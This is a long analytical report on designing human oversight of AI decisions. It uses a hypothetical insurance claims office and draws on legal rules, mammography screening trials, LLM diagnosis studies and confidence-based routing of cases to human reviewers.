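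In September 2026, California adopted a stricter rule that bans firing decisions made by AI alone. A right of appeal can't satisfy such a ban, because a person has to take part before the worker loses the job. An employer who wants that person to improve the decision should have them gather information the AI lacks, such as whether the worker's output fell because a machine was broken.

### Green's objection

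In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials can override the algorithm or that their involvement is meaningful. He argues that all of them depend on people recognising and correcting the algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do. In the experiments he reviews, people follow bad advice, override good advice and sometimes add their own biases.

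Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed system by pointing out that an official has the final say, so the requirement helps the agency adopt a system it should have rejected. When the system harms somebody, the blame falls on the official instead of those who built or bought it.

He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

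The bail study supports the first part of Green's argument, since about 90% of the judges who could override the tool did worse than it. Even supporters of oversight accept much of the second part. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight can create an illusion of control and that overseers can become scapegoats. But Green's evidence mostly concerns people who judge individual cases with the algorithm's advice in front of them, so it is much weaker evidence about auditors who have time to establish the truth, or managers who can switch a system off.

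A formal requirement for human review can easily produce useless checking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small exercise in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. The researchers told them that university rules required a human check and gave them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The exercise was part of workshops on interface design and did not measure how many errors people catch, but many real reviewers have similar workloads.

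### What the replies to Green justify

One reply is that the people affected by a decision are owed a hearing and an answer as well as accuracy. Many people also think it degrading for a machine to make such a decision with nobody taking responsibility. Human intervention could serve these purposes even if it corrected no errors on average.

This supports a right to contest decisions much more than it supports requiring a person to sign every letter, but a right to contest can't replace other checks. Suppose 300 of the claims AI's 600 monthly errors are wrongful refusals, and one in ten of the customers affected appeals. Even if the office decides every appeal correctly, 270 customers don't get the money they are owed. They might include those least able to write a complaint. The office can only find them by auditing refusals that nobody has challenged.

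The other reply is that lawmakers could require tested performance instead of a person's presence. This keeps much of Green's argument, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. A rule could, for example, require reviewers to catch at least 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturn no more than 1% of its correct decisions. In the claims office, reviewers who only just met this standard would correct 180 errors a month and introduce 94 new ones. The office could measure their catch rate by placing known mistakes among real cases.

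Such a rule would be harder to satisfy with a token reviewer. It would also stop regulators from relying on override rates, which are ambiguous. A reviewer who overturns 1% of decisions may be approving the rest without checking them, or may be supervising a system that is rarely wrong.

But tested performance can't be the only duty. Gaube and colleagues note that compliance criteria for oversight are hard to make measurable. Some decisions have no correct answer to test against, and a catch rate doesn't show whether anyone listened to the customer. It is probably best to combine a performance standard for people who check outputs with a separate right to be heard for the people affected.

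### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They name three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. For a handler who reviews refused claims, these would be:

| Condition | Example in the claims office |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The file includes the customer's photographs as well as the AI's summary |
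| The reviewer can detect it | The one photograph that contradicts the summary isn't buried among sixty others |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The handler can tell storm damage from old rot |
| The reviewer is able to act | The handler has the authority and skill to reverse the refusal, and is willing to |
| The intervention is feasible | Reversing it takes minutes and still helps the customer |

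The conditions work like a chain. Suppose the information is available for 80% of wrongful refusals, the handler notices it in half of those, interprets it correctly in 80% of the rest, and then acts in 90%:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288

The handler catches about 29% of the wrongful refusals, although most of the success rates for the individual steps seem respectable. If better screens raised the share of problems the handler notices from 50% to 70%, the handler would catch about 40% of the wrongful refusals. Giving the handler more authority would help less, because they already act on 90% of the problems they recognise.

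Faas and colleagues also draw on four requirements from Sterz and others, which partly overlap with these. An overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. The last two are easy to overlook in a legal checklist.

Usefully, the framework does not place all oversight on the person who handles the case. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the system's performance. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, they found that two overseers could be unsure which of them was responsible. They tried it in four fields, but only to document and think through oversight, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces harm.

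### Do the claims office's refusals comply?

If the office is in the EU and handles ordinary household claims, its AI is probably not high-risk. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out. The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's draft guidelines as excluding systems used solely for claims management. The final guidelines, which the Commission must publish by August 2027, could change this, so the office should check again when they are published.

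Article 22 of the GDPR very likely does apply, because refusing a claim can deprive a customer of money they are owed under a contract. If the AI refuses claims by itself, or a handler signs its refusals without examining them, the office has to meet the conditions for automated decisions:

| Duty | Does the office meet it? |
|---|---|
| A legal basis for automating the refusal | Uncertain if it relies on the contract, clearer if customers freely and explicitly consent |
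| Telling customers that the decision is automated, with meaningful information about the logic | Only if the office adds this to what it tells customers |
| Letting customers give their view and contest the refusal | Yes, through appeals |
| Human intervention by someone who can change the outcome | Yes, if the appeals handler has the authority, the full file and enough time |

The legal basis is the weakest point, because the office used to decide claims without AI and a regulator may doubt that automation is "necessary" for the contract. The office can reply that the AI makes half as many errors, but it can't count on winning. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract even where a person could have made the decision. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR amendments in that package were still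 under negotiation after the AI Omnibus took effect.

The office also can't dismiss an appeal just because the customer has sent nothing new. The right to human intervention doesn't depend on new evidence, so the handler has to consider the whole file again.

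## At which stage of the workflow the person belongs

The stage at which people enter the workflow limits which errors they can catch, however careful they are. In a claims office, an appeals handler sees a case only after the AI has refused the claim and the customer has received the letter. The office could also bring people in before the AI analyses any claims, alongside it, between its answer and the letter, or only for unusual claims.

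### Before the analysis

Before the analysis, the director of the claims office decides what the AI should predict, someone chooses the records and checks where they came from, and they agree how to score the answers. At this stage, they can catch errors that would otherwise affect every claim. If the office trained its AI to predict whether staff refused a claim, instead of whether the claim was valid, the AI would learn to repeat the staff's mistakes.

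Such errors are very hard to see later. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. The algorithm used patients' past health costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm passed over many who needed help. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor checking scores one by one would probably not have noticed the problem, since the algorithm predicted what its designers had built it to predict.

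This work takes perhaps a few weeks and delays the launch, but it doesn't hold up any letters. It typically fails because people choose whatever measure is easiest to get, as with health costs, or treat their choices as final. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

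### In parallel

In the parallel arrangement, a person and the AI judge the same file without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. A third person or further investigation settles any disagreement.

The claims office's staff and AI would agree on 8,600 claims a month and disagree on 1,400. Suppose an investigator settles the disagreements and gets 90% of them right. The office then makes 140 errors on those claims, plus 200 where staff and AI agreed on a wrong answer, for a total of 340 compared with 600 for the AI alone. But if the investigator gets less than 71% of the disagreements right, the office would do better to accept the AI's answer every time.

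The parallel position takes the most staff time. At ten minutes per claim, the staff's judgments alone take about 1,670 hours a month, and each letter has to wait for them. It can also fail because people combine the two answers badly. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Two parties who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

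The extra work of parallel judgment is easier to justify where two people already judge every case, as in European breast screening. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists couldn't see the AI's result, and scans above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The AI replaced one of two readers there, but the claims office has only one handler per claim, so it should usually reserve parallel judgment for a random sample.

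### After the analysis, before the decision takes effect

Here the AI answers first. A reviewer then sees its answer and the file, and approves or overrides the answer before the letter goes out. The reviewer can catch absurd answers, misread documents and errors on claims where they know something the AI doesn't. Even at two minutes per letter, review takes about 330 hours a month, and every letter has to wait in the reviewer's queue. Reviewers typically fail by signing without reading or by overturning correct answers. Approval is most useful just before a step that nobody can undo, such as an AI agent sending a payment abroad.

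The AI can also provide the second look. The person decides first, and the AI raises an alert only if its own result differs greatly from the person's. This arrangement mainly catches the person's errors, so it suits work that a person has to do anyway.

### At exceptions only

The office can let the AI decide ordinary claims and send the others to a specialist. It might select those claims by type or by the AI's confidence, though using confidence requires a well-chosen threshold. If 300 claims a month go to the specialist and each takes an hour, the specialist needs 300 hours a month, and only those customers wait for review.

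The specialist can't correct errors in claims they never see. If 60 of the AI's 600 errors are among the 300 exceptions, the other 540 go out unchecked. The typical failure is therefore a wrong answer on a claim that looks ordinary.

### After the decision

Once the letters have gone out, people can handle appeals, audit samples and monitor outcomes. They can use facts that didn't exist earlier and find patterns that nobody could see in a single case.

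Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw its alerts one patient at a time could not have worked out these rates.

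Supervising after the decision costs little and delays no letters, but some customers have already been harmed. If the office takes three months to notice a fault, the AI will have decided 30,000 claims by then. Organisations often fail at this stage because they listen only to people who complain, or because the analyst who finds a problem has no power to stop the system.

### Who answers first

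When a person and an AI both judge a case, the order matters because whoever sees the first answer tends to start from it and adjust too little. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, raters became much worse at correcting the model after seeing its candidate answers.

The absence of a warning can mislead people too. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

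Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six cases. Those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes more time but keeps the AI's errors from influencing the person's judgment. This improves the final decision only if someone resolves the disagreements well. Suppose the claims handlers decide first and then see an alert on each of the 1,400 claims where the AI disagrees. If they accept half the alerts at random, the office gets 9,100 claims right, which is more than the staff's 8,800 but fewer than the AI's 9,400.

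In audits and tests, and wherever a third party or new evidence can settle disagreements, the person should judge before seeing the AI's answer. If the person instead has to give the best possible answer at once, being anchored to the stronger AI's answer may improve the result.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, tested a combination of these positions. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary mammography screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which exclude 19 of the women.

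In the AI group, the system first gave each scan a risk score. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is consistent with the 44% reduction in reading in the trial's interim report.

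| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

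The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have substantially more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result was within that limit. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

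The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but may overstate the benefit. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so unless the difference was due to chance, many of the extra ones would probably otherwise have appeared after the follow-up period, or never. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

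At least one radiologist read every scan, so MASAI doesn't test AI reading alone and can't show whether the radiologists made the results better or worse than the AI's own. It does show that a screening programme can drop the second reader for most scans without losing accuracy, at least with experienced radiologists and the one AI system and type of mammography machine used in the trial.

### Germany's PRAIM study

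The PRAIM study tested AI that gives radiologists information at two different moments. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of scans as "normal" before radiologists opened them. For scans it rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

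With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's because the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some read the "normal" scans with it, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and the size of the gain depends on that correction. More than half of the additional cancers were a non-invasive type that may never become dangerous. Vara, the company that makes the software, took part in the study.

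The alert is a good model for a second look by a machine. It appeared after radiologists had made their first judgment. They saw it on 2,233 scans, accepted it on 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result, about 12% of all cancers in the AI group. Scans that met the alert criterion took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 for scans with neither label, but they made up only 1.5% of the total. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

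The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less attentive. Among scans that the software classed as normal, they found about 23 cancers per 100,000 when neither reader used the AI software (25 in 107,164) and about 13 per 100,000 when at least one did (20 in 154,891). Anchoring would produce this difference, but the difference isn't proof of anchoring, because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose their own software. But Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may also discourage unnecessary recalls.

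### Scans that nobody reads

If a person adds so little to scans the AI tags as normal, a screening programme might stop having people read them. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with "normal"-tagged scans to find those 20 cancers. Reading every scan with that tag once, at the average of 39 seconds, takes about 1,700 hours. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, they would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

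*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a Spanish trial that applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the second, the AI declared low-risk scans normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

The AI strategy reduced reading by 63.6% and found 228 cancers instead of 198. It also recalled 14.8% more women, which exceeded the trial's preset limit. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. Of those 24, 11 were among the 19,917 scans that the AI strategy left unread. Two people would each have to read about 1,800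 such scans to find one more cancer.

Humans read every woman's scans in the trial because the standard strategy covered everyone. So the researchers could count the 11 cancers, but the results don't include cancers that both strategies missed. Radiologists found the additional cancers in scans they read with AI support, so leaving scans unread saved work without improving detection. The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, says in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers this use. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want further studies of the legal and safety questions.

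An AI has already passed a trial of screening for diabetic eye disease with no specialist checking its answers. Sánchez cites the trial, which tested 900 people with diabetes. The AI found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the eye disease.

### Doctors with language models

Diagnosis with language models seems to contrast with breast screening. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Those with GPT-4 had no set workflow, so each decided when to consult it and what to ask.

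The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone, which may explain part of the gap. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients without a doctor.

A later trial used the same scoring method and varied whether the doctor or the AI went first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 physicians to one of two workflows with a customised version of GPT-4. In one, the doctor could see the AI's analysis from the start. In the other, the doctor answered first, and the AI then gave its own view and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed.

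| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's answer | 75% | |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) | |

Both workflows improved on unassisted doctors, but the differences between the two in overall score and time could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, than those who judged first. Although this was a secondary result in a small trial, it counts against the view that people should always judge first, because doctors who start from a stronger analyst's answer may score higher even if they lose some independence.

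The trial also showed that a model can anchor on a person's answer. In the doctor-first workflow, physicians pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it hadn't. An office that wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore run it on the file before adding the handler's conclusion.

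Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening than in diagnosis because it points to a spot that a radiologist can quickly inspect, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible, but no trial has tested it. The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because the screening trials mostly compare AI support with radiologists alone, while the diagnosis trials also score the AI by itself. Everett and colleagues' doctors also did better with AI than unassisted doctors did, but neither of the study's workflows did better than the AI alone.

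### Matching the position to the reason

The reasons for keeping a person in charge of a task also suggest at which stage that person should work. In the claims office, most of these are reasons to give the person a role other than approving every letter.

| Reason for keeping a person | Position | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| They know something the AI doesn't | Before the analysis, or before the letter if the fact arrives late | Adds the fact to the file and runs the AI again |
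| The goal is unsettled | Before the analysis | Decides how bad each kind of error is |
| No correct answer exists | Before the analysis and after the decision | Writes the rule, then audits how the AI applies it |
| The claim is unlike those in the test | Exceptions only | Investigates it and gathers new evidence |
| Customers may try to deceive the AI | Exceptions and after the decision | Investigates suspicious claims and audits random ones |
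| An error would be severe or irreversible | Between the AI's answer and the action, for those claims only | Approves or blocks the action |
| Someone must answer to the customer | After the decision, or before it where the law requires | Hears the objection and can change the outcome |
| Nobody knows whether staff add anything | In parallel, on a random sample | Judges the claim without seeing the AI's answer |

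## Which cases to send to a person, and how many

A claims office that reserves people for exceptions has to decide which claims count as exceptions. It can name some in advance, such as boat claims, but many of the AI's errors are on claims that look ordinary. To find those, the office can use the AI's confidence, which is the probability the AI assigns to its own answer being right. The office then accepts the answers the AI is confident in and sends the other claims to a handler.

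### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the AI is right about a claim with probability a, and a handler with probability h. An error costs L dollars and a review costs r dollars. If the AI's answer stands, the expected cost is (1 − a) × L. If the claim goes to the handler, whose answer then counts, the expected cost is (1 − h) × L + r. The office should therefore send the claim to the handler when

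(h − a) × L > r

Low confidence alone does not satisfy this rule. If the AI is right on 60% of a certain kind of claim and handlers on 55%, the office should leave those claims to the AI, however much an error costs.

The office can't know a and h for a single claim, but it can measure them for groups of past claims. Suppose it sorts last month's claims by the AI's confidence:

| | Claims | AI right | Staff right |
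|---|---|---|---|
| **AI confident** | 8,000 | 7,840 (98%) | 7,100 (89%) |
| **AI uncertain** | 2,000 | 1,560 (78%) | 1,700 (85%) |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 9,400 (94%) | 8,800 (88%) |

The staff are worse than the AI overall but better on the uncertain claims. If the office routes those 2,000 claims to them, it gets 7,840 + 1,700 = 9,540 claims right, or 95.4%. That is 140 fewer errors than the AI would make alone, a gain of 1.4 percentage points out of the 4 that perfect routing could add. At $6 a review, the office pays $12,000, or about $86 per error avoided. If an error costs less than that, the office should let the AI decide everything.

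The $86 is an average, so it doesn't tell the office how many claims to route. The office might find this when it splits the 2,000 uncertain claims into two halves:

| | AI right | Staff right | Errors avoided | Review cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 least confident** | 700 | 830 | 130 | $46 |
| **Other 1,000** | 860 | 870 | 10 | $600 |

If an error costs $100, reviewing all 2,000 claims saves $14,000 and costs $12,000. Reviewing only the first half saves $13,000 and costs $6,000, which leaves the office $5,000 better off than reviewing them all. The office should start with the claims where staff have the largest advantage and stop when the next batch would cost more to review than it saves.

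Counting all errors equally can also mislead, because the director considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment. Suppose that on the uncertain claims, staff make 200 fewer wrongful payments than the AI but 60 more wrongful refusals. That is 140 fewer errors, but the gain is equivalent to preventing only 200 − 3 × 60 = 20 wrongful payments, and the reviews cost $600 for each of those 20.

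### What people do with the AI's assessment

The calculation so far uses the staff's accuracy when they judge alone. The office could also show them the AI's assessment of each uncertain claim, which might help or mislead them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to choose which cases to automate and what to show people about the rest, and tests it on fact-checking, where each statement is either true or false.

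Their method needs a calibrated AI, which means that about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely turn out to be true. If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true and decides alone, it is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". It picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two.

V(x) is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the assessment x. To maximise accuracy, an organisation should automate a case when

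V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

For example, if an AI rates a statement 90% likely to be true and decides alone, it is right 90% of the time. A person who sees this rating could do equally well by always agreeing, and better if they also knew something useful. If people who see a 90% rating are right only 80% of the time, they are overruling the AI too often, and the organisation should automate those cases. Perfectly rational reviewers would never do worse than the AI whose rating they see, so automation would save review costs but could not improve accuracy.

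The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI arrived at it or which other cases the organisation automated. If so, an organisation can measure V once and then calculate how any mix of automation and human review would perform. The assumption can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the experiment, their judgments were only weakly correlated once the researchers controlled for the correct answer. Handlers' judgments may be much less independent of the AI's if both read the same file.

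### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw an assessment from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access. They could search the web themselves and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

The participants were right on 73.5% of the statements, and GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3%, but there were large differences between cases. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, the participants were right 62% of the time and the AI alone would have been guessing. When the AI put it below 33% or above 69%, the participants did worse than if they had simply agreed with the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%.

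From these results, Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024, they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy:

| Policy | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show people the AI's assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show people no assessment of the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
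| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a rough assessment with only three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points and beat letting people decide every case with the AI's assessment by 2.6 points. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them.

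When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's assessment raised their accuracy by more than 3 points. Once the confident cases were automated, seeing it added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The benefit shrank because people no longer saw the confident cases, where the AI's assessments were most useful. The remaining assessments all lay between 33% and 69%, which gives a reviewer little to go on, and people's accuracy hardly changed within that range.

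Automation also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every one with the AI's assessment. If automated statements count as zero seconds, the average fell to 20 seconds when the policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and showed people its assessment on the rest. It fell to 16 seconds when the policy automated the same cases but didn't show the assessment on the rest. This last policy, the simplest form of routing, was about as accurate as the best one and took the least human time.

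A more sophisticated way of combining the two judgments would not have helped much. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula making the best use of both the AI's assessment and the participant's stated probability would be 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for the best policy they tested.

### Why people overruled a confident AI

The participants did badly on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting distrust of the AI by only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who distrusted the AI but were not overconfident. A claims office therefore can't assume that the remedy is to persuade its handlers to trust the AI more.

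In the fact-checking data, exaggerating the AI's confidence so that people give it more weight would work only until they noticed. The researchers calculate that once people learned to correct for the exaggeration, their accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they reached with honest assessments.

Telling reviewers what kind of cases they are getting is more useful. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy under which the AI approves statements it rates more than 58% likely to be true and people judge the rest without seeing its assessments. They predict that people who still believe about two thirds of the statements are true would get 61.2% of them right, compared with 65.3% if they knew what share of the statements they receive is actually true. An office that automates approvals and sends only probable refusals to its handlers should therefore tell them what share of those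 claims usually turns out to be valid.

### A stronger model leaves less to route

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues also estimate what would happen with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, using web search. They recruited no new participants. Instead, they kept the V(x) from the first stage and replaced GPT-4o's assessments with Sol's on a sample of 5,000 statements:

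| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best mix still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but its advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 before rounding. Sol gives few assessments near 50%, where people help most. Most of the statements sent to people are near the edge of the uncertain range, where people are only slightly better than the AI. Out of 10,000 statements, people would review 1,390 and prevent about 40 errors. At the claims office's price of $6 a review, each error prevented would cost about $210.

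The estimate is better evidence of the direction of change than of the size of the gain. It assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. It also concerns lay people checking facts that anyone can look up, so it can't show how much a handler with private information would add. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, they found that the supposedly correct answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all its apparent errors, Sol's true error rate would be closer to 5% than to 14%.

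A new model can make the claims office's routing rule out of date, so after each update the office should recalculate which claims its staff still decide better than the AI. It can do this with little extra work by recording the AI's answer on every claim it routes to a person, then comparing the AI's answer and the person's with the outcome.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Routing needs a signal that picks out the cases where people have an advantage. Xu et al. and Shi et al. found that routing by confidence gained little or nothing in their tests, even though people could have corrected many of the AI's errors.

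Suppose the claims AI labels 2,000 claims as uncertain, but its labels are no better than random. It is right on 94% of those claims, the same as on the rest, and the staff are right on 88%. Sending them to the staff adds 120 errors and costs $12,000. Routing also fails if the AI correctly identifies the claims it finds harder, but those claims are even harder for people. If the AI is right on 78% of the uncertain claims and the staff on 70%, routing adds 160 errors.

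An AI's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for routing. If an AI reports 94% confidence on every claim and is right on 94% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the office can't use its confidence to choose between claims. Another AI might report 99% on its easy claims and 97% on its hard ones, while being right on 98% and 78%. Its confidence is far too high on the hard claims, but it still separates them from the easy ones. The office can correct the numbers by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy it observed at that level. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar when they sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and used the share of true statements in each bin.

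The office can test the signal in four steps:

1. It collects past claims with known outcomes that nobody used to build or adjust the AI, and sorts them into ten equal groups by confidence.
2. It calculates the AI's accuracy in each group. If accuracy doesn't rise with confidence, the signal is useless for routing.
3. It has staff judge a random sample from each group under the conditions in which they will work, and compares their accuracy with the AI's on the same claims.
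4. It chooses a threshold and tries it on a later month's claims.

A single number can summarise the second step: the probability that a randomly chosen claim the AI got right has higher confidence than a randomly chosen claim it got wrong, counting ties as half. The score is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. In the claims office, the AI is confident in 83% of its right answers and uncertain about 73% of its wrong ones. With only these two levels of confidence, the score is 0.78.

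The third step matters more, because a good score shows that the AI's errors are concentrated in certain claims, but not that people would correct them. This step doesn't need a huge sample. Suppose the office tests 400 uncertain claims, and on 23% of them either staff or the AI is right and the other is wrong. If staff's accuracy is 7 percentage points higher than the AI's, their true advantage is probably between about 2 and 12 points. At $6 a claim, the test costs $2,400.

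How the office obtains the AI's confidence can also affect the result. In the fact-checking study, the researchers first took GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. When they instead asked it to state a probability, its own accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%, and that of the best mix with people fell from 75.7% to 70.7%. Stated probabilities often appear rounded, which makes them less informative. Some newer models don't readily give access to the underlying probabilities, so an office may have to ask for stated ones. It should test these rather than assume that results from another method apply.

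Signals other than confidence can also be used to choose cases. The MASAI trial used a cancer risk score to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. The claims office could try the type of claim, the amount of money or the number of missing documents, and put each through the same four steps.

### Sending one question instead of a whole claim

A review takes less time if the handler has to settle only one point. The AI might be able to resolve everything in a water damage claim except whether the pipe burst before the policy began. The office could ask a handler to find that out and leave the rest to the AI.

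*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose such points. Its rule favours a point if it strongly affects the final decision and the AI's assessment leaves much of the human judgment unexplained. A point on which the AI is usually wrong may not be worth a person's time if it hardly affects the decision.

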